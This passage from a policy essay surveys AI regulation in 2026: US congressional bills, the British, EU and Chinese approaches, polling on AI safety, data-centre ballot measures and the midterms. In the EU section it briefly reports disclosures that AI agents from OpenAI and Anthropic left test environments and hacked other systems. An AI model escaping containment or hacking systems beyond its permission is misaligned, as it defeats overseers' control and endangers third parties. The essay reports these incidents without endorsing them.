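Trump still opposes federal AI legislation, according to Duball. On 29 September the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report and that consensus was elusive. If rules go out of date that quickly, Congress has a reason to let a regulator update them, but Johnson did not draw that conclusion.

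In June 2026, a bipartisan group of members of Congress circulated a draft that would have created a federal framework for AI and temporarily preempted some state laws, according to Pillsbury. A House Republican also introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report serious safety incidents.

By early December there were three stronger proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws, so all three reject the approach of Trump's December 2025 order. They differ in how much they would restrain developers:

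- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers of advanced models get approval before release, the kind of requirement that Trump's June order disclaims.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow.

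The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for, and it has one Republican backer. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. Amodei expected a dangerous swarm of agents to become possible by September 2027, a year earlier.

### Putting growth first without calling the risk a hoax

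Gold described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that governments should not set ground rules for AI. Britain, the European Union and China also hope that AI will make them richer, and all three have described loss of control over AI as a real risk in official documents.

Britain is the clearest case. Its government agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), by the technology investor Matt Clifford. They include special zones where developers can build data centres faster, and twenty times as much public computing power by 2030. Clifford also wanted regulators to report each year on how they had helped AI grow. At the plan's launch, ministers cited an estimate that AI could eventually raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year.

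The same plan recommended continuing to support the government's AI Safety Institute. A month later, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. But the institute kept studying whether AI systems could escape human control, and it publishes many of its findings, including its December 2026 results on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models.

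The British government promised binding rules for the most capable AI models in July 2024 but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Its AI Security Institute relies on companies to give it access, so Britain has mostly funded research into the danger and has done less to limit it.

The European Union has binding rules but has postponed many of them. Its AI Act of 2024 puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had said that the technical standards companies needed were late and that simpler rules would make Europe more competitive.

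The EU did not postpone its powers over general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The Act's preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention.

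Kratsios would rather regulate AI sector by sector, but the EU gave companies more time to comply with its rules on particular uses and kept its controls on frontier models. That is a sensible way to put growth first if ordinary uses bring most of the economic benefit and frontier models pose most of the danger.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in an account carried by Reuters, that the Commission planned to use its new powers to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption may protect the companies, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, European law, like Trump's June order, does not reliably cover models that their developers are still testing.

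China has the most ambitious plan to spread AI through its economy. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The next month Chinese standards officials published a second version of their *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists AI systems escaping human control as a risk. The framework is better evidence of what officials are willing to say than of what they enforce, because China's binding rules mostly concern political content.

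In September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump played it down, saying "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," according to Rugaber and colleagues. He still accepted a small safety measure with China while arguing that America must win the AI race.

### What Americans want

Most Americans favoured safety rules well before the Hugging Face attack. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness, surveyed 3,128 adults. They were asked to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Keeping the rules won by 80% to 9%, with support from 88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans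 and 79% of independents. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts.

People would probably give up less growth than the Gallup question suggests. The question combines AI safety with data security, so someone who only worries about identity theft would also choose the first policy. It also gave no dollar figure for going slower, and fewer people might have chosen that policy if Gallup had told them the delay would cost each household $1,000 a year.

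Republicans and Democrats differ more about whether to trust the government to regulate AI than about AI itself. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and found that about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Trump was president at the time, and people tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it.

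People can also want rules without fearing extinction. In a mid-2025 YouGov poll, 43% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. If that figure and Gallup's 80% describe the same public, at least 37% of adults would accept slower development without being concerned about extinction. Even if the hoax claim persuaded everyone that AI cannot wipe out humanity, many people could still want regulation for other reasons.

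All these polls came before Trump's posts of September 2026, so they don't show how many people believe him. Republicans may have become less worried since he called the danger a hoax, because voters often follow their party's leader on subjects they know little about. The attack on Hugging Face may have made people more worried.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how people respond to warnings of AI catastrophe. They showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Some headlines warned of catastrophe, some described present harms such as bias, and others emphasised AI's benefits. The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout.

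This is evidence against the complaint that talk of doom distracts the public from everyday problems. It also shows that warnings can change people's minds, so it matters whether the warnings are true. But reading a few headlines is very different from hearing a president dismiss the danger for months, and people may become more or less worried without changing how they vote.

*AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

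### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota.

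Capital B reports that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Someone can have all three worries and still use a chatbot every day. But someone who fears that AI will escape human control gains little when one town rejects a data centre, because the company can build it in another. Trump made a similar point in September when he warned that continued opposition would drive data centres overseas.

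The votes also came from places where people were already fighting over construction. They are good evidence that the industry faces opposition from its neighbours, but much weaker evidence of opinion in the country as a whole.

The administration has treated complaints about electricity bills very differently from fears of extinction. In March, Trump got seven technology companies to sign a pledge that new data centres would not raise household electricity prices, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). In September he added that executives would give more help to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. These attempts to compensate people imply that the cost is real. Yet in his posts of 14 September he had described a single conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers", as if everyone with either concern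 were on the same side.

### How far AI swayed the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Most of these issues concern AI's current effects, and none depends on whether AI could kill everyone.

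Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside the ballot measures and some local races. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly, while groups favouring AI safety had done well. These records are weaker evidence of what voters think about AI than they seem, because when one party wins by a wide margin, a group's record depends heavily on how many of that party's candidates it supported, many of whom would have won anyway.

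Whatever caused the result, it matters for regulation because Democrats will control the committees from January 2027. WilmerHale expects them to put AI at the top of their agenda, hold hearings and issue subpoenas. They could ask why CAISSI stopped publishing and what the auditors have found. Passing a strong law will be harder because Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so many Republicans would have to vote for rules that their president opposes.
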